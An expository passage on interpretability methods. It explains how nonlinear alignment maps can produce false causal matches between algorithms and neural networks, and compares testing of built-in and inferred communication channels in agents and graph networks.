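The reason is roughly this. Suppose the map translates each sentence's state into one part for the order of the names and another for everything else, and the analyst combines the order from one sentence with the rest from another. If no real sentence produces that combination, the map can translate it back into any state, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. A sufficiently complex map can do this for every pair of sentences, so the match shows what the map can do and hardly anything about the network. As with the pair (3, 2), the match depends on states that the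 network doesn't produce by itself.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the task with two names on Pythia models with random weights, and a nonlinear map matched the algorithm to these models perfectly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

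In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, the choice of map also changed where the information seemed to be. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map the researchers tried, which they attributed to the maps not being complex enough.

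New data can reveal some of these false matches. The match was poor when the test sentences had names that didn't occur in the map's training data. Linear maps also followed the model's ability more closely during training, which is a reason to prefer them. But they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Restricted tests still have some value despite the theorem, but a positive result also rests on an assumption about how networks store information.

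### What a given channel leaves open

With a built-in channel, the experimenter can replace the whole message without having to search for a direction, which prevents the illusion. In the table for the small network, replacing both numbers left the output at 1, which correctly showed that the component passed nothing on. Analysts can also replace a head's whole output, but the result doesn't identify the receiver, as with Richard Wang's frozen heads.

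A channel built into the design may not be the only route for information. Suppose one agent sees a red or green light, sends a symbol, and then moves left for red or right for green. If the other agent can see this movement, replacing the symbol may not change what it does, because the movement also reveals the colour. In a graph network, information about one node's state can still reach another node through a shared neighbour after the experimenter deletes the edge between them. To measure all the information that passes from one part to another, the experimenter has to block every route.

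A vector message also has no natural coordinates, and extra numbers can further hide its content, as in the graph networks for particles. An analyst who wants to know which part of a message means "red" has to search for directions again, with the same risk of illusions and arbitrary translations. Sutter and colleagues' argument requires only states that distinguish the inputs, so it can apply to messages as well as layers.

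The table compares what each kind of test has to establish.

| Step | Given channel | Inferred channel |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the message | Read it from the program | Search, then repeat the test on new data |
| Replace it | Use another message that the sender could send | The same, and check that no dormant path causes the effect |
| Compare with a control | Original message, or one from another round | Also other components of equal size, and other tasks |
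| Interpret "no effect" | Check other routes and the receiver's own evidence | Also check for compensation by any later component |
| Interpret an effect | The receiver depends on the message | The model depends on the component; the receiver needs its own test |
| Say what it means | Vary one feature of the input at a time | The same |

### Who sends, who receives and what it means

The comparison suggests that a built-in design fixes the sender and the receiver, but analysts have to attribute the content whether the channel is built in or inferred.

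The best objection comes from the graph networks that learned forces. Cranmer and colleagues' derivation shows that, in networks that meet its conditions, each message must be the force multiplied by a matrix. The content follows from the architecture, the task and the network's success, so no analyst has to guess it from examples.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply widely. The derivation doesn't fix the matrix, so it doesn't determine what any single number stands for, or even whether the messages are forces or accelerations. It also requires a task in which the messages have to add up to a known quantity, which isn't true of referential games or a language model's text. So the second half of the rule should be weaker. Design and task can narrow down the content, sometimes to a single family of codes, and analysts have to work out the rest.

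However, the design only fixes who can send and receive. An agent that emits the same symbol in every round is a sender by design but conveys nothing. The design also specifies only whole agents, nodes or experts, so finding which part of an agent produces the message requires the same search as in a transformer. That search may not lead to a single part. When Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in single heads of layer 8, they couldn't switch any answers. With the two most important heads together, they switched fewer than 20%, and they needed all twelve heads to recover the full signal.
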